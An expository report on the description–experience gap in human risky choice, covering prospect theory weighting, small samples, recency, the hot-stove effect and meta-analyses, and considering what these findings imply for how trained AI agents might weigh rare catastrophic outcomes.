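# The description–experience gap in human risky choice as a model for trained agents

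## Risks people read about and risks they live through

People choose differently when they read the odds of a gamble than when they learn the same odds by trying it. Psychologists call the first kind of choice a decision from description and the second a decision from experience, and the difference between them is the description–experience gap. For example, people who read that a gamble has a 10% chance of a large loss tend to choose as if the loss were more likely than that, while people who aren't told the odds and instead try the gamble repeatedly tend to choose as if it were less likely.

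*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) introduces the subject with the example of vaccination. A parent who looks up the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis reads that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has a seizure. The family doctor knows the same figures but has also vaccinated patients for years, and nearly all of them were fine. If people give a rare event more weight when they read about it than when they draw on experience, the parent and doctor can disagree about the vaccine even though both have their facts right.

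The same split might appear in AI systems. A trained system can choose by patterns learned in training, without ever multiplying a probability by a payoff. This report calls such a system a learned-heuristic agent. If these agents resemble people, verbal claims about vast stakes should sway them even when the claims are very unlikely to be true, as in Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a wallet and promises an astronomical return. They should also neglect rare disasters that occurred in their own experience. The first prediction is based on how people treat odds they read about and the second on how people treat odds they live through, so either could hold without the other.

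### Expected value, expected utility and decision weights

To say that people give an outcome too much weight, one needs a standard for the right amount. The oldest standard is expected value, which goes back to letters that Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat exchanged about gambling problems in the mid-1600s. Multiply each possible payoff $x_i$ by its probability $p_i$ and add up:

$$EV = \sum_i p_i x_i$$

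A gamble that pays 4 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing has an expected value of 3.2, so someone who chooses by expected value alone will take it over a sure 3.

As an account of what sensible people do, this ran into trouble early. In the St. Petersburg paradox, people will pay only a modest sum for a gamble whose expected value is infinite. Daniel Bernoulli's repair was to replace money with utility, a measure of how much the money is worth to the person, which rises more and more slowly as the sum grows:

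$$EU = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)$$

An expected-utility maximizer computes this sum for every option and chooses the option with the highest total. Bernoulli replaced payoffs with utilities but did not change the probabilities, so a 10% chance still counts for exactly a tenth. If the agent ends up with the same probabilities after reading a table as after a thousand trials, it makes the same choice and shows no description–experience gap.

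People do not choose this way. The most influential account of how they depart from it is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Prospect theory keeps the multiplication but replaces the probability with a decision weight, a number that measures how much an outcome influences the choice. Researchers infer these weights from people's choices. So when psychologists write that people overweight a 1% chance, they mean that people choose *as if* it were larger than 1%, though the same people might report the chance correctly if asked.

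Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, point out that the weights in this literature refer to a gamble's true probabilities rather than the frequencies a person happened to see. Suppose someone samples a gamble, never encounters the rare loss, and chooses as if it did not exist. By the standard definition she underweights the loss, even though she has not distorted anything she saw. Much of the later debate over the gap is about how many people who underweight rare events have, like her, accurately weighted what they saw.

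For described gambles there is a curve. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure amounts of money over three one-hour sessions, and fitted each student's choices with the function

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

Here $p$ is the stated probability, $w(p)$ is the decision weight, and $\gamma$ determines how much the two differ. They are equal when $\gamma = 1$. The median student had $\gamma = 0.61$ for gains and 0.69 for losses.

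For a 1% chance of a gain, the function gives a weight of 0.01^0.61 / (0.01^0.61 + 0.99^0.61)^(1/0.61), which is about 0.0603 / 1.090, or 0.055. The 1% chance therefore has as much influence as a 5.5% chance would have on someone who took probabilities at face value. A 10% chance gets a weight of 0.186, but an 80% chance gets only 0.607, because the function underweights likely outcomes.

The raw answers are less regular than the curve suggests. The median student valued a 1% chance of winning $200 at $10, five times its expected value, and a 1% chance of winning $400 at $12, three times its expected value. For losses, the median figure was $3 for a 1% chance of losing $200, 1.5 times the expected loss, and $14 for a 1% chance of losing $400, 3.5 times the expected loss. All four answers show overweighting in the as-if sense, but the multiple ranges from 1.5 to 5.

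Tversky and Kahneman claimed a reasonably good fit only for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, so the worked value above is already outside that range. They wrote that very small probabilities "can be either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether", which is a real obstacle to using the curve on claims about vast stakes. For a probability of one in a million, the formula gives a weight roughly 220 times the true probability, but no data support that number. Their findings are equally compatible with people ignoring such a chance completely.

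### Three ways of giving people experience

Almost all of the evidence behind prospect theory came from described gambles. To study choices based on experience, experimenters let people play gambles quickly using two unlabelled buttons on a computer screen. Each button hides a gamble, and clicking it shows one outcome drawn at random. Hertwig and Erev (2009), in *The description–experience gap in risky choice*, sort these experiments into three set-ups.

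In free sampling, people can click either button as often as they like, in any order, without affecting their payoff. When they have seen enough, they choose one button for a single draw that counts. Because looking is separate from choosing, people can get a better picture of the odds by clicking a few more times before they commit.

In the second set-up, people choose repeatedly, often for a hundred rounds or more, and every click counts toward their earnings. After each click they see only what the chosen button paid, which researchers call partial feedback. Learning and earning now conflict, because people can learn about a button only by taking whatever it pays, and they stop learning about it if they give up on it.

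Full feedback is the same repeated game, except that after each click people also see what the other button would have paid. This removes the conflict between earning and learning, because people can find out about the other button without giving up money on the one they prefer.

The large differences between the three set-ups matter a lot for some questions, but the gap runs in the same direction in all of them. Hertwig and Erev show this with six problems from a set of 120. Each problem was a choice between a safe option and a risky one whose rarer outcome had a probability of 0.1 or less. Twenty people worked on each problem in each set-up, with 100 choices per problem in the two feedback versions. People with experience tended to take the risk when the risky option usually paid its better outcome, and to play safe when it rarely did. People who read descriptions of the same gambles leaned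 the other way in both cases.

### Sixty-three percent against twenty

The contrast is clear in choices between the gamble from above, which pays 4 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, and a sure 3. When Kahneman and Tversky described this choice to people in 1979, only 20% took the gamble. Barron and Erev (2003), in *Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions*, put the same two options behind unlabelled buttons and let people find out what each one paid. People then took the gamble in 63% of their choices.

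*Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"* (Blavatskyy, 2003), which goes through the results problem by problem, reports that the 63% is an average over 400 rounds and 48 people. It therefore mixes early clicks, made when people knew nothing about the options, with late clicks, made after they had seen hundreds of outcomes. The other problems with a rare extreme outcome fit the same interpretation. In one, 72% chose a sure 3 over a 10% chance of 32. In another, 60% chose a 10% chance of losing 32 over a sure loss of 3.

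Blavatskyy wanted to show that a rule of thumb can explain the majority choices without the more complex learning model that Barron and Erev had proposed. Suppose people prefer whichever option is more likely to give the higher outcome when each is drawn once. They would take the gamble on 4, which beats the sure 3 in 80% of draws, but not the gamble on 32, which loses to the sure 3 in 90% of draws. By his account, this rule matches the majority in every problem where it favours one option, and choices split 51% to 49% in the one problem where it favours neither (4 with probability 0.2 against 3 with probability 0.25).

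The head-to-head rule depends only on which payoff is bigger, not on how much bigger, so someone who followed it would treat a 10% chance of losing 32 the same as a 10% chance of losing 32,000. An observer who saw them choose only between small sums would conclude that they underweight rare losses, without realizing that they ignore the size of the loss. A learned-heuristic agent might well ignore size too, and this would matter much more for large disasters than for small losses.

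The comparison with Kahneman and Tversky was flawed, however, because it varied two things at once. People in the 1979 study read the odds and chose once, while Barron and Erev's participants learned from outcomes and chose hundreds of times. Repetition alone can change how people choose. A gamble with a good average is a better bet over 400 rounds than over one, because the good draws have more chances to offset the bad ones.

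### Six problems, one hundred students

Hertwig and colleagues reran six problems from Barron and Erev's experiment to separate the effect of experience from the effect of repeated choice. One hundred students at the Technion in Haifa took part, fifty in each group. The description group read the payoffs and probabilities on a screen. The experience group saw two buttons and could click them to sample outcomes until they felt ready to make a single choice that counted. Each student worked on three of the six problems, so each problem had 25 people per group. Everyone then played out their chosen options for money.

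*The Role of Information Sampling in Risky Choice*, a later book chapter by Hertwig, Barron and the same two colleagues, describes how one student handled the first problem. She clicked the safe button seven times and saw a 3 each time. She clicked the other button eight times, saw seven 4s and one 0, and chose that gamble.

The table shows the share of each group that chose H, the option with the higher expected value. An option listed with a probability pays nothing the rest of the time.

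| Problem | Option H | Option L | Rare event | Chose H, description | Chose H, experience | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 at 0.8 | 3 for sure | 0, at 0.2 | 36% | 88% | +52 |
| 2 | 4 at 0.2 | 3 at 0.25 | 4, at 0.2 | 64% | 44% | −20 |
| 3 | −3 for sure | −32 at 0.1 | −32, at 0.1 | 64% | 28% | −36 |
| 4 | −3 for sure | −4 at 0.8 | 0, at 0.2 | 28% | 56% | +28 |
| 5 | 32 at 0.1 | 3 for sure | 32, at 0.1 | 48% | 20% | −28 |
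| 6 | 32 at 0.025 | 3 at 0.25 | 32, at 0.025 | 64% | 12% | −52 |

The average absolute difference is 36 percentage points. All six differences are in the direction expected if people with experience gave the rare event less weight than people with a description did. Five are statistically significant. The exception is Problem 2, and Hadar and Fox (2009) note in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience* that other researchers have not consistently replicated that difference. Across the six problems, the experience group's choices also had a correlation of 0.93 with those of Barron and Erev's participants, who chose hundreds of times rather than once, so repetition does not seem to cause the differences.

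The signs in the last column depend on whether the rare event is good or bad and whether it belongs to the option with the higher or lower expected value. Two problems illustrate this. For simplicity, suppose that money counts at face value and that the weights on a gamble's two outcomes add up to one.

In Problem 1 the rare event is getting 0. If its weight is $\pi$, the gamble is worth $4(1-\pi)$, which is more than the sure 3 only when $\pi$ is below 0.25. The true probability is 0.2, so someone who weights it correctly takes the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman's curve for gains gives the likely outcome a weight of 0.607, which leaves 0.393 for the 0 and makes the gamble worth only about 2.4. As that weighting predicts, most of the description group (64%) took the sure 3. A weight below 0.2 makes the gamble look better than it is, and 88% of the experience group took it.

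In Problem 3 the rare event is a loss. The choice is between a 10% chance of losing 32 and a sure loss of 3. The gamble is worth $-32\pi$, so it is the better option when $\pi$ is below 3/32, or about 0.094. The true probability, 0.1, is just above this threshold, so correct weighting favours the sure loss. Overweighting strengthens that preference, because on the curve for losses a stated 10% gets a weight of about 0.17, which makes the gamble feel like a loss of 5.4. In the description group, 64% chose the sure loss. Even slight underweighting, to 0.09, favours the gamble, and 72% of the experience group chose it.

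In each of the six problems the two options have nearly equal expected values, 3.2 against 3 or 0.8 against 0.75, so a small change in weight is enough to reverse the choice. A 52-point swing in choices therefore does not mean that the underlying weights differ by anything like 52 points. In Problem 3, for example, a weight of 0.09 and a weight of zero both favour the gamble, so we cannot tell from the table whether people discount a rare disaster slightly or ignore it completely. That difference matters for the prediction about trained agents.

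Problem 2 is Problem 1 with both winning probabilities divided by four (0.8 becomes 0.2, and certainty becomes 0.25). Dividing both by the same number cannot change which option has the higher expected utility, so an expected-utility maximizer who prefers H in one problem must prefer H in the other. In the description group, the share choosing H rose from 36% in Problem 1 to 64% in Problem 2. This is a version of the Allais paradox, a classic violation of expected utility theory, and Kahneman and Tversky had found the same switch, from 20% to 65%. In the experience group, the share choosing H fell from 88% to 44%, so people who learned from experience also violated expected utility theory, but in the opposite direction.

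The evidence that the description group *overweighted* rare events is weaker than the slogan suggests. In Problem 5, the curve gives the 10% chance of 32 a weight of 0.186, which makes the gamble worth about 6, twice the sure 3. The gamble still ranks higher after allowing for the slight curvature that Tversky and Kahneman found in how people value money. Yet only 48% of the people who read the odds took it. The 28-point gap in that problem is real, but it is between an experience group that clearly avoided the gamble and a description group that split almost evenly. Such a gap shows that one group weighted the rare event less than the other did, but not whether either group weighted it too much or too little compared with its probability.

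The average effect across later studies is a good deal smaller than 36 points. The table also doesn't show why the groups differed. People in the experience group typically clicked only about fifteen times before choosing, and Hadar and Fox argue that much of the gap arises because the experience group had less information than the other group.

### How rare the rare events were

Hertwig and colleagues counted an event as rare if its probability was 0.2 or less. They called this cut-off somewhat arbitrary and suggested that later work might replace it with a sliding rule, under which rarer events are underweighted more strongly. The rare event had a probability of 0.2 in three of their six problems, which most people outside the field would not call rare, and 0.1 in two others. The smallest probability they tested was 0.025, which appeared in one problem as a chance to win.

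The sums were also small. Participants received $4.50 for taking part and two cents for each point, so the 32 points at stake in the largest gambles were worth 64 cents. The worst outcome in the experiment was losing that much, which had a one-in-ten chance of happening. A seizure after vaccination, at about 1 in 14,000, is some 350 times rarer than the rarest event these students faced, and the disasters people fear from AI systems may be rarer still. It would be safer to extend the result to such low probabilities if the data showed that underweighting grew steadily as probabilities fell, but six problems that differ in payoffs, in sign and in whether they include a sure option are too few to establish such a trend.

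## Why rare events go missing from experience

The students in the experiment by Hertwig and colleagues could sample as much as they liked, but the median student stopped after 15 clicks, or about seven per button. Samples that small often misrepresent how frequent a rare event is, and they tend to understate it.

### What a short sample leaves out

Suppose 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble whose rare event has a probability of 0.1. On average they see the event twice. The probability of seeing it exactly $m$ times is

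$$P(m) = \binom{20}{m}\, 0.1^m\, 0.9^{20-m}$$

which is 0.122 for zero sightings and 0.270 for one. So about 392 people see the event once at most, 285 see it twice, and 323 see it three times or more. The average is still two, because some people in the last group see it five or six times. But someone who judges by her own 20 draws is more likely to think the event too rare than too common.

The cause is the skew, or lopsidedness, of the binomial distribution. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, give the formula for $N$ draws at probability $p$:

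$$\text{skew} = \frac{1-2p}{\sqrt{Np(1-p)}}$$

At $p = 0.1$, the skew rises from 0.27 for 100 draws to 0.60 for 20 and 1.01 for 7. It also grows as the event gets rarer.

Skew does not guarantee that most people undercount. With seven draws at $p = 0.1$, 48% of people never see the event, but the other 52% see it at least once in seven, which is more often than its true rate. Erev notes in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* that most samples of size $k$ will miss the event altogether when $(1-p)^k > 0.5$. This holds for up to six draws at $p = 0.1$ and up to 13 at $p = 0.05$. *The effect of sample size and cognitive strategy on probability estimation bias* disputes the common view that small samples naturally make people act as if rare events were less likely than they are. The exact number of draws clearly matters for events with a probability of 0.1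 or 0.2, but most people's experience will contain no example of a much rarer event. If a seizure follows 1 vaccination in 14,000, a doctor would have to vaccinate about 9,700 children to have an even chance of seeing one.

In the 2004 experiment, 78% of the students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the problem with a 10% chance of winning 32, 18 of 25 never saw the 32. The skew of small samples cannot explain all of this, because with seven draws per button, only about 59% of people would fall below the expected count by chance across the six problems. In the two problems where the rare event was a 0 with probability 0.2, 49 of 50 students saw the 0 less often than expected, although the chance of this is at most 80% for any number of draws.

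Wulff and colleagues give more reliable figures, drawn from 55 data sets (40,246 choices) in which people decided for themselves when to stop sampling. The median sample was 20 draws overall, 14 when one option was a sure thing and 22 when both were gambles. In 36% of trials, people chose before they had seen every possible outcome. The frequencies they saw matched the true probabilities in only 1% of trials.

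The Haifa students' choices were closely related to the outcomes they saw. When the rare event was good, they picked the option containing it 23% of the time if they had seen it less often than expected, and 58% of the time if they had seen it at least as often as expected. For bad rare events, the figures were 92% and 50%. In the problem with a 10% chance of losing 32, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Students who took their samples at face value would behave roughly this way, but these figures do not settle whether people with accurate samples would choose the same way as people who read the odds.

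It is less clear why people stop so early. Hertwig and colleagues noticed that seven draws per button is close to the usual estimate of how many items short-term memory can hold. But in the studies that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, the correlation between working memory and the number of draws was 0.38 in one study and close to zero or slightly negative in others. Higher stakes can lead people to draw more. In one experiment, people drew 33 times instead of 11 when the experimenters multiplied the payoffs by ten.

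Another possible reason is that small samples make choices look easy, which leaves people little reason to continue sampling. The student who saw seven 4s and one 0 averaged 3.5 from the gamble and 3 from the other button, a difference of 0.5 when the true difference was 0.2. Wulff and colleagues found the same exaggeration across their data. The median difference between the two averages people saw was about 40% of the larger average, compared with 19% for the expected values in described problems.

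### Recency and the decision to stop

An event that someone has seen can still have little influence if it happened long ago. Recency is the tendency for later outcomes to affect a choice more than earlier ones. It reduces the influence of rare events because the last few outcomes before a choice probably do not include one.

The usual model of recency keeps a running value $Q$ for each option and moves it part of the way towards each new payoff $R$:

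$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha R$$

The larger $\alpha$ is, the faster old outcomes fade. A gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 with probability 0.1 has an expected value of −0.1, slightly worse than a sure 0. A learner with $\alpha = 0.3$ that has seen a long run of gains values the gamble at about 1. A loss lowers that value to 0.7 − 3 = −2.3. The next four gains raise it to −1.31, −0.62, −0.13 and 0.21, at which point the learner again prefers the gamble to the sure 0.

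Hertwig and colleagues looked for recency by dividing each student's draws from each button into an early and a late half. The averages in the early halves predicted 59% of final choices, and those in the late halves predicted 75%. Later results were mixed. Of the 21 results that Wulff and colleagues tallied, ten showed recency, nine showed no effect of order, and two showed the opposite, with early outcomes counting for more.

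Their reanalysis of the raw data found that the disagreement depended on who decided when to stop drawing. When people decided, the later outcomes predicted between 4 and 8 percentage points more of their choices than the earlier ones did, depending on how the researchers divided the sequence. When the experimenter fixed the number of draws, there was no reliable difference. A lack of trials that could reveal a difference doesn't explain this result. When each button's draws were split in half, the early and late halves favoured different options in 40% of the fixed-length trials, compared with only 30% of the trials where people chose when to stop.

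Forgetting explains this pattern poorly, because it should have produced more recency in the fixed sequences, which were longer on average. The running-value model doesn't explain it well either, because it predicts equal recency in both cases. Wulff and colleagues suggest that people who must decide when to stop may keep updating a running value, while people with a fixed number of draws can wait until the end and judge the whole sequence.

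Wulff and colleagues consider an alternative, optional stopping, in which the outcomes themselves determine when the search ends. For example, a person might add a point to a tally whenever a draw favours the gamble, subtract one whenever a draw favours the other button, and stop at plus or minus three. Her last draw always agrees with her choice, because it completed the tally, but her first draw may not. Her later draws will therefore tend to predict her choice better than her earlier ones, even though she weighted them all equally. Wulff and colleagues simulated two stopping rules and confirmed that optional stopping can produce recency in the data, though they do not find either explanation fully satisfying. If optional stopping is the right explanation, part of the apparent neglect of older outcomes in these experiments is a result of when people stop drawing.

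### Choosing from a handful of memories

Short samples and optional stopping can't explain what people do in a long repeated game with full feedback, because after 100 rounds a player has usually seen a 10% event about ten times, whichever button she pressed. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had at least 25 people play the gamble above for 100 rounds, as a comparison group for language models. These players took the losing gamble in 71% of their choices.

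One explanation is that people remember many outcomes but recall only a few each time they choose. Suppose someone recalls $k$ past rounds at random and takes the gamble if its average payoff in those rounds is above 0. If $k$ is 10 or less, a single recalled loss of 10 outweighs the gains, because at most nine of the recalled rounds can be gains. They therefore take the gamble only when they recall no loss, which happens with probability $0.9^k$.

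The table shows how often someone following this rule chooses each of three gambles over a sure 0. The first is the gamble above, and the second reverses its signs. The third makes the loss a hundred times rarer and a hundred times larger (1,100 with probability 0.001), which leaves the expected value at about −0.1.

| Outcomes recalled | Usually gain 1, lose 10 at 0.1 | Usually lose 1, gain 10 at 0.1 | Usually gain 1, lose 1,100 at 0.001 |
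|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 73% | 27% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% | 99.5% |
| 7 | 48% | 52% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% | 99.0% |

Horowitz and Plonsky also offered people the reversed gamble, whose expected value is +0.1, and people took it in only 28% of their choices. If everyone recalled three outcomes, the averages would be almost exactly the 71% and 28% observed for the two gambles. I think this match is weak evidence, because a mixture of people who recall one outcome, people who recall ten and people who press buttons at random could produce the same averages.

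The last column matters more for large disasters. With three recalled outcomes, making the loss rarer raises the gambling rate from 73% to 99.7%, even though the gamble is no better on average. Like Blavatskyy's head-to-head rule, this one does not depend on the size of a loss, provided the loss outweighs the recalled gains. Someone who recalled three outcomes would still take the first gamble 73% of the time if the possible loss were 10,000 instead of 10.

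Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022), in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, tested random recall against the running-value model on data from 246 people recruited online. Participants chose among three keys for 100 rounds at a time and saw what all three paid. In one version, a safe key always paid 0.6. A moderately risky key paid 2 minus a "tax" but lost 20 in 3% of rounds. A very risky key paid 1.5 but lost 20 in 6% of rounds.

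The tax represents a penalty on reckless behaviour. At a tax of 0.4, the moderate key has the highest expected value, 0.95. Raising the tax to 0.8 lowers this value to 0.56, so the safe key becomes the best option and the very risky key, at 0.21, the worst. But in most rounds the very risky key now pays more than either of the others. Many people switched to it, and the accident rate (the chance of losing 20 on a given choice) rose from 2.6% to 3.8%.

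Both models can reproduce this rise. An earlier reanalysis used the running-value model to argue that about a third of the participants reacted almost entirely to the latest outcome. To compare the models fairly, Erev and colleagues gave them the same rule for turning values into choices, fitted them to each person's choices at some tax levels, and predicted that person's choices at another. The random-recall model predicted better for 157 people (64%).

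The size of the recency effect helps explain the result. In the two versions with a constant safe payoff, people were typically 16 percentage points more likely to choose a key after a round in which it had paid best than after other rounds. The recall model predicted about the same difference, whereas the running-value model predicted 41 points. Neither model captured how often people pressed the same key again, which they did in roughly 80% of rounds. The recall model predicted between 58% and 71%. Erev and colleagues claim only that random recall is the better approximation, and it was not better for more than a third of the participants.

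### The wave after a rare event

Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015), in *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, documented that the influence of a rare, extreme outcome falls and then rises again. In Erev's summary of the typical results, people are least influenced by the outcome three rounds after it happens, and its influence then grows to a peak 11 to 16 rounds after the event. If people relied on a fading running value, a rare loss would instead frighten them most immediately afterwards, and the fear would then wear off.

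The human players in Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment showed the same dip. They were most likely to take the losing gamble three rounds after it lost 10, and least likely to take the reversed gamble three rounds after it gained 10. Immediately after an outcome, 33% of those who had just taken the losing gamble switched away if it had lost 10, compared with 22% if it had gained 1, as ordinary caution would predict. But among those who had just played safe, 58% switched to the gamble after seeing it lose 10, compared with 48% after seeing it gain 1. Surprise seems to make people change their choice, even when it confirms that they were right.

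Plonsky and colleagues explain the wave by supposing that people look for patterns. In their account, people recall earlier points that followed a similar run of outcomes, and pick the option that did best then. Erev gives an example in which this is sensible. A button pays −1, −1, −1, +2 over and over. After 15 rounds its average is −0.4, but anyone who has noticed the pattern will press it in round 16 instead of taking a sure 0. That choice relies on only three of the 15 outcomes, those of rounds 4, 8 and 12.

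When the outcomes are independent, the same habit produces small samples by accident. Erev considers someone in round 64 of the gamble that usually pays 1 and sometimes loses 10, who judges similarity by the last three outcomes. If none of the three was a loss, about 44 earlier moments look similar, and the gamble's average over them is positive with probability 0.495. If the only loss among the three came exactly three rounds ago, only about 4.7 earlier moments look similar. A sample that small often contains no further loss, so the probability of a positive average rises to 0.593. A recent loss can therefore make another one look less likely, because few earlier moments resemble the present.

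This calculation explains why sensitivity drops after a rare event, but not why it then slowly rises. A person who compares only three outcomes cannot tell a loss four rounds ago from one 14 rounds ago. To produce the rest of the wave, people would have to compare longer sequences or do something else as well. In Plonsky and colleagues' full model, people usually follow sequences but sometimes respond to trends.

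### The hot stove

When people see only the payoffs of the options they choose, they stop learning about an option once they stop choosing it. A learner who happens to overrate an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, while one who underrates it stays away and never finds out. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never do so again, but will never jump on a cold one either. They offered it as an alternative to explaining caution by a dislike of risk.

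Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that sampling an option less after poor results, without avoiding it completely, is enough to bias a learner's estimate of it. Suppose an option's payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. She then takes a plain average of all the payoffs she saw.

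If a learner's first two payoffs average +1, they add up to 2. She then takes ten more, which add nothing on average, so her expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If her first two average −1, she takes only one more, and her expected final average is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but bad starts shift the final average more. Across all possible starts, the final average has a mean of −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up below the true value of 0. The bias is proportional to the standard deviation of the payoffs, so it makes volatile options look worse than steady ones. It reverses if people sample more after a bad start than after a good one.

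Better statistics do not fully remove the problem. Denrell shows that Bayesian learners, who properly account for how much evidence they have, are right on average in this situation. But when payoffs and prior beliefs are both normally distributed, most of these learners still underestimate the option, and the average is right only because a minority overestimate it by more.

The hot-stove effect and small samples both discourage people from choosing an option with rare gains, because it usually disappoints. When losses are rare instead, the few outcomes people recall usually make the gamble look good, but the hot-stove effect can keep them away from it for a long time after one bad draw.

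Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, tried to measure how much the hot-stove effect matters relative to reliance on small samples. He had 42 students in Kyoto repeat three of Barron and Erev's problems for 400 rounds each, seeing only what they earned. They chose an 80% chance of winning 4 over a sure 3 in 48% of rounds, compared with 63% in the earlier experiment. They chose a 10% chance of winning 32, a problem where both mechanisms favor the safe option, in 22% of rounds, compared with 28%. Fujikawa concludes that the two mechanisms are about equally important.

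The evidence for that is rather thin. Barron and Erev's participants also saw only their own earnings, so the lower figure in Kyoto is a difference between two groups of people rather than an effect of hiding information. The individual results also vary widely. Three of the 42 students chose the gamble on 4 exactly once in 400 rounds, which looks like avoidance after a single bad outcome. Two others never chose it, so a bad outcome from the gamble cannot explain why they avoided it.

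Comparisons between types of feedback give better support. In *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect*, Plonsky and Erev (2017) analysed a wide range of learning experiments. They found that rare gains produce the wave in general, but rare losses produce it only when people see the payoffs of both options, not just the one they chose. One would expect this pattern if people who see only the chosen option's payoff avoid the gamble after a loss. Fujikawa also points out that most of the clearest demonstrations of underweighting come from experiments with free sampling, forced sampling or full feedback, where people can learn about an option without receiving its payoffs.

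How much the effect protects people depends on how soon they experience a loss. An extreme learner would play the gamble until its first loss and then never return. If the loss has a probability of 0.1, 52% of such learners will have quit after seven rounds and 88% after 20. If the loss is 1,100 and has a probability of 0.001, more than half will still be playing after 690 rounds, without ever having experienced the loss.

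## How much of the gap remains when people have seen the true frequencies

People can neglect a rare event because they never saw it, or because they saw it and gave it too little weight. Students who stopped after a few draws often never saw the rare event. Horowitz and Plonsky's players kept taking a losing gamble even after they had seen its loss about ten times.

How far the human finding applies to trained systems depends on which of these explains it. A system trained on a million episodes will encounter a one-in-a-thousand disaster about a thousand times. If people neglect rare events only because their samples are short, there is no reason to expect such a system to neglect that disaster. It would still probably never encounter a one-in-ten-million disaster. If people underweight rare events even after seeing them at their true rate, more data may not help.

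### The average gap and where it nearly disappears

Wulff and colleagues' full data cover more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. For each problem, they identified the option someone would choose if they underweighted the rare event, then calculated how many more people chose it after sampling than after reading the odds. Across the 33 data sets that allowed this comparison, the average difference was 9.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the 36 points in the Haifa experiment. The difference was in the expected direction in 21 of the 33. Choices also agreed with prospect theory, using Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, 13.4 percentage points less often among people who had sampled.

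The size of the gap depends heavily on the type of problem. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe. When both options were risky, it nearly disappeared in the direct count of choices and shrank considerably in the comparison with prospect theory. Wulff and colleagues summarize the gap for these problems as about 7.5 points.

One reason may be that two risky options often both contain a rare outcome, so the effects of underweighting them cancel out. Many of these problems also can't reveal a gap, because overweighting and underweighting rare events favour the same option. This happens in 40% of the choices between two risky options, compared with 13% of the choices that include a safe one. The small figure is therefore partly a failure of measurement. But few alternatives outside the laboratory are truly safe, and an AI system choosing between two plans that each have a small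 chance of going badly wrong faces the kind of problem for which the evidence of a gap is weakest.

In the pooled data, the gap grows as events become rarer, but only when one option is safe. This trend is weak evidence of how people weight what they see, because most participants chose their own sample sizes, and the rarer an event is, the more likely a short sample is to miss it. Practice reduced the gap, but paying people according to their choices made no detectable difference.

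### The case for sampling error alone

Fox and Hadar (2006) argued that the Haifa experiment gives no evidence of a new way of weighting probabilities. They reanalysed the students' choices using the frequencies each student had seen instead of the true probabilities. For example, 18 students never saw the prize of 32. To them the gamble was a button that paid nothing, so choosing a sure 3 over it reveals nothing about how they weight rare events. *Beware of black swans* (de Palma, Abdellaoui and colleagues, 2014) reports that the choices fit prospect theory well once the observed frequencies replace the true ones.

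The experience group made only 150 choices, too few to establish the shape of a weighting curve. In another reanalysis of the same experiment, which Wulff and colleagues attribute to Hau and colleagues, fitting Tversky and Kahneman's function gave $\gamma = 0.99$, or almost no distortion. The two analyses differ on whether the students overweighted the rare events they saw, but neither shows underweighting.

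If Fox and Hadar are right, the gap should close when both groups have the same information. Wulff and colleagues collected eleven attempts to test this. The table groups them by method.

| How experimenters reduced sampling error | Remaining gap (points) | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the payoffs so that people would draw more | 13.0 | Samples still differ from the true odds |
| Required large samples, such as 100 draws | 14.8, 14.8, 19.8 | People can't decide when to stop |
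| Required large samples that match the odds exactly | 18.7, 22.7 | People can't decide when to stop, and later draws may depend on earlier ones |
| Let people stop freely but steered their draws towards the odds | 26.1, 4.1 | Later draws depend on earlier ones |
| Described one person's sample to another person | 4.8, 10.0 | Some choices become trivial |
| Kept only the trials with accurate samples | 3.5 | Fewer trials remain |

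The weighted average of these gaps is 14.8 points. This is larger than the 9.7-point average for ordinary studies, which did not limit sampling error, probably because of the choice of problems. One option was safe in 84% of the choices in data sets where experimenters fixed the number of draws, and in all of the choices where they steered the draws. Ordinary studies find a 20-point gap when one option is safe, which is a fairer comparison. By that rough standard, removing most of the sampling error removes about a quarter of the gap.

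The individual results vary so much that either side can cite some in its support. The largest and smallest gaps come from the same experiment, by Camilleri and Newell (2011). The gap was 26.1 points over all trials with steered draws, but only 3.5 points in the trials where people had seen the rare event at its true rate. This is good evidence for Fox and Hadar, since it compares trials within one experiment rather than studies that differ in many ways.

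Researchers also find small gaps when they describe one person's sample to another (yoking), but this is partly an artefact. If the sampler never saw the 32, the reader must choose between 0 for certain and 3 for certain, and both people will take the 3. Pairs like this pull the measured gap towards zero regardless of how people treat rare events they have seen.

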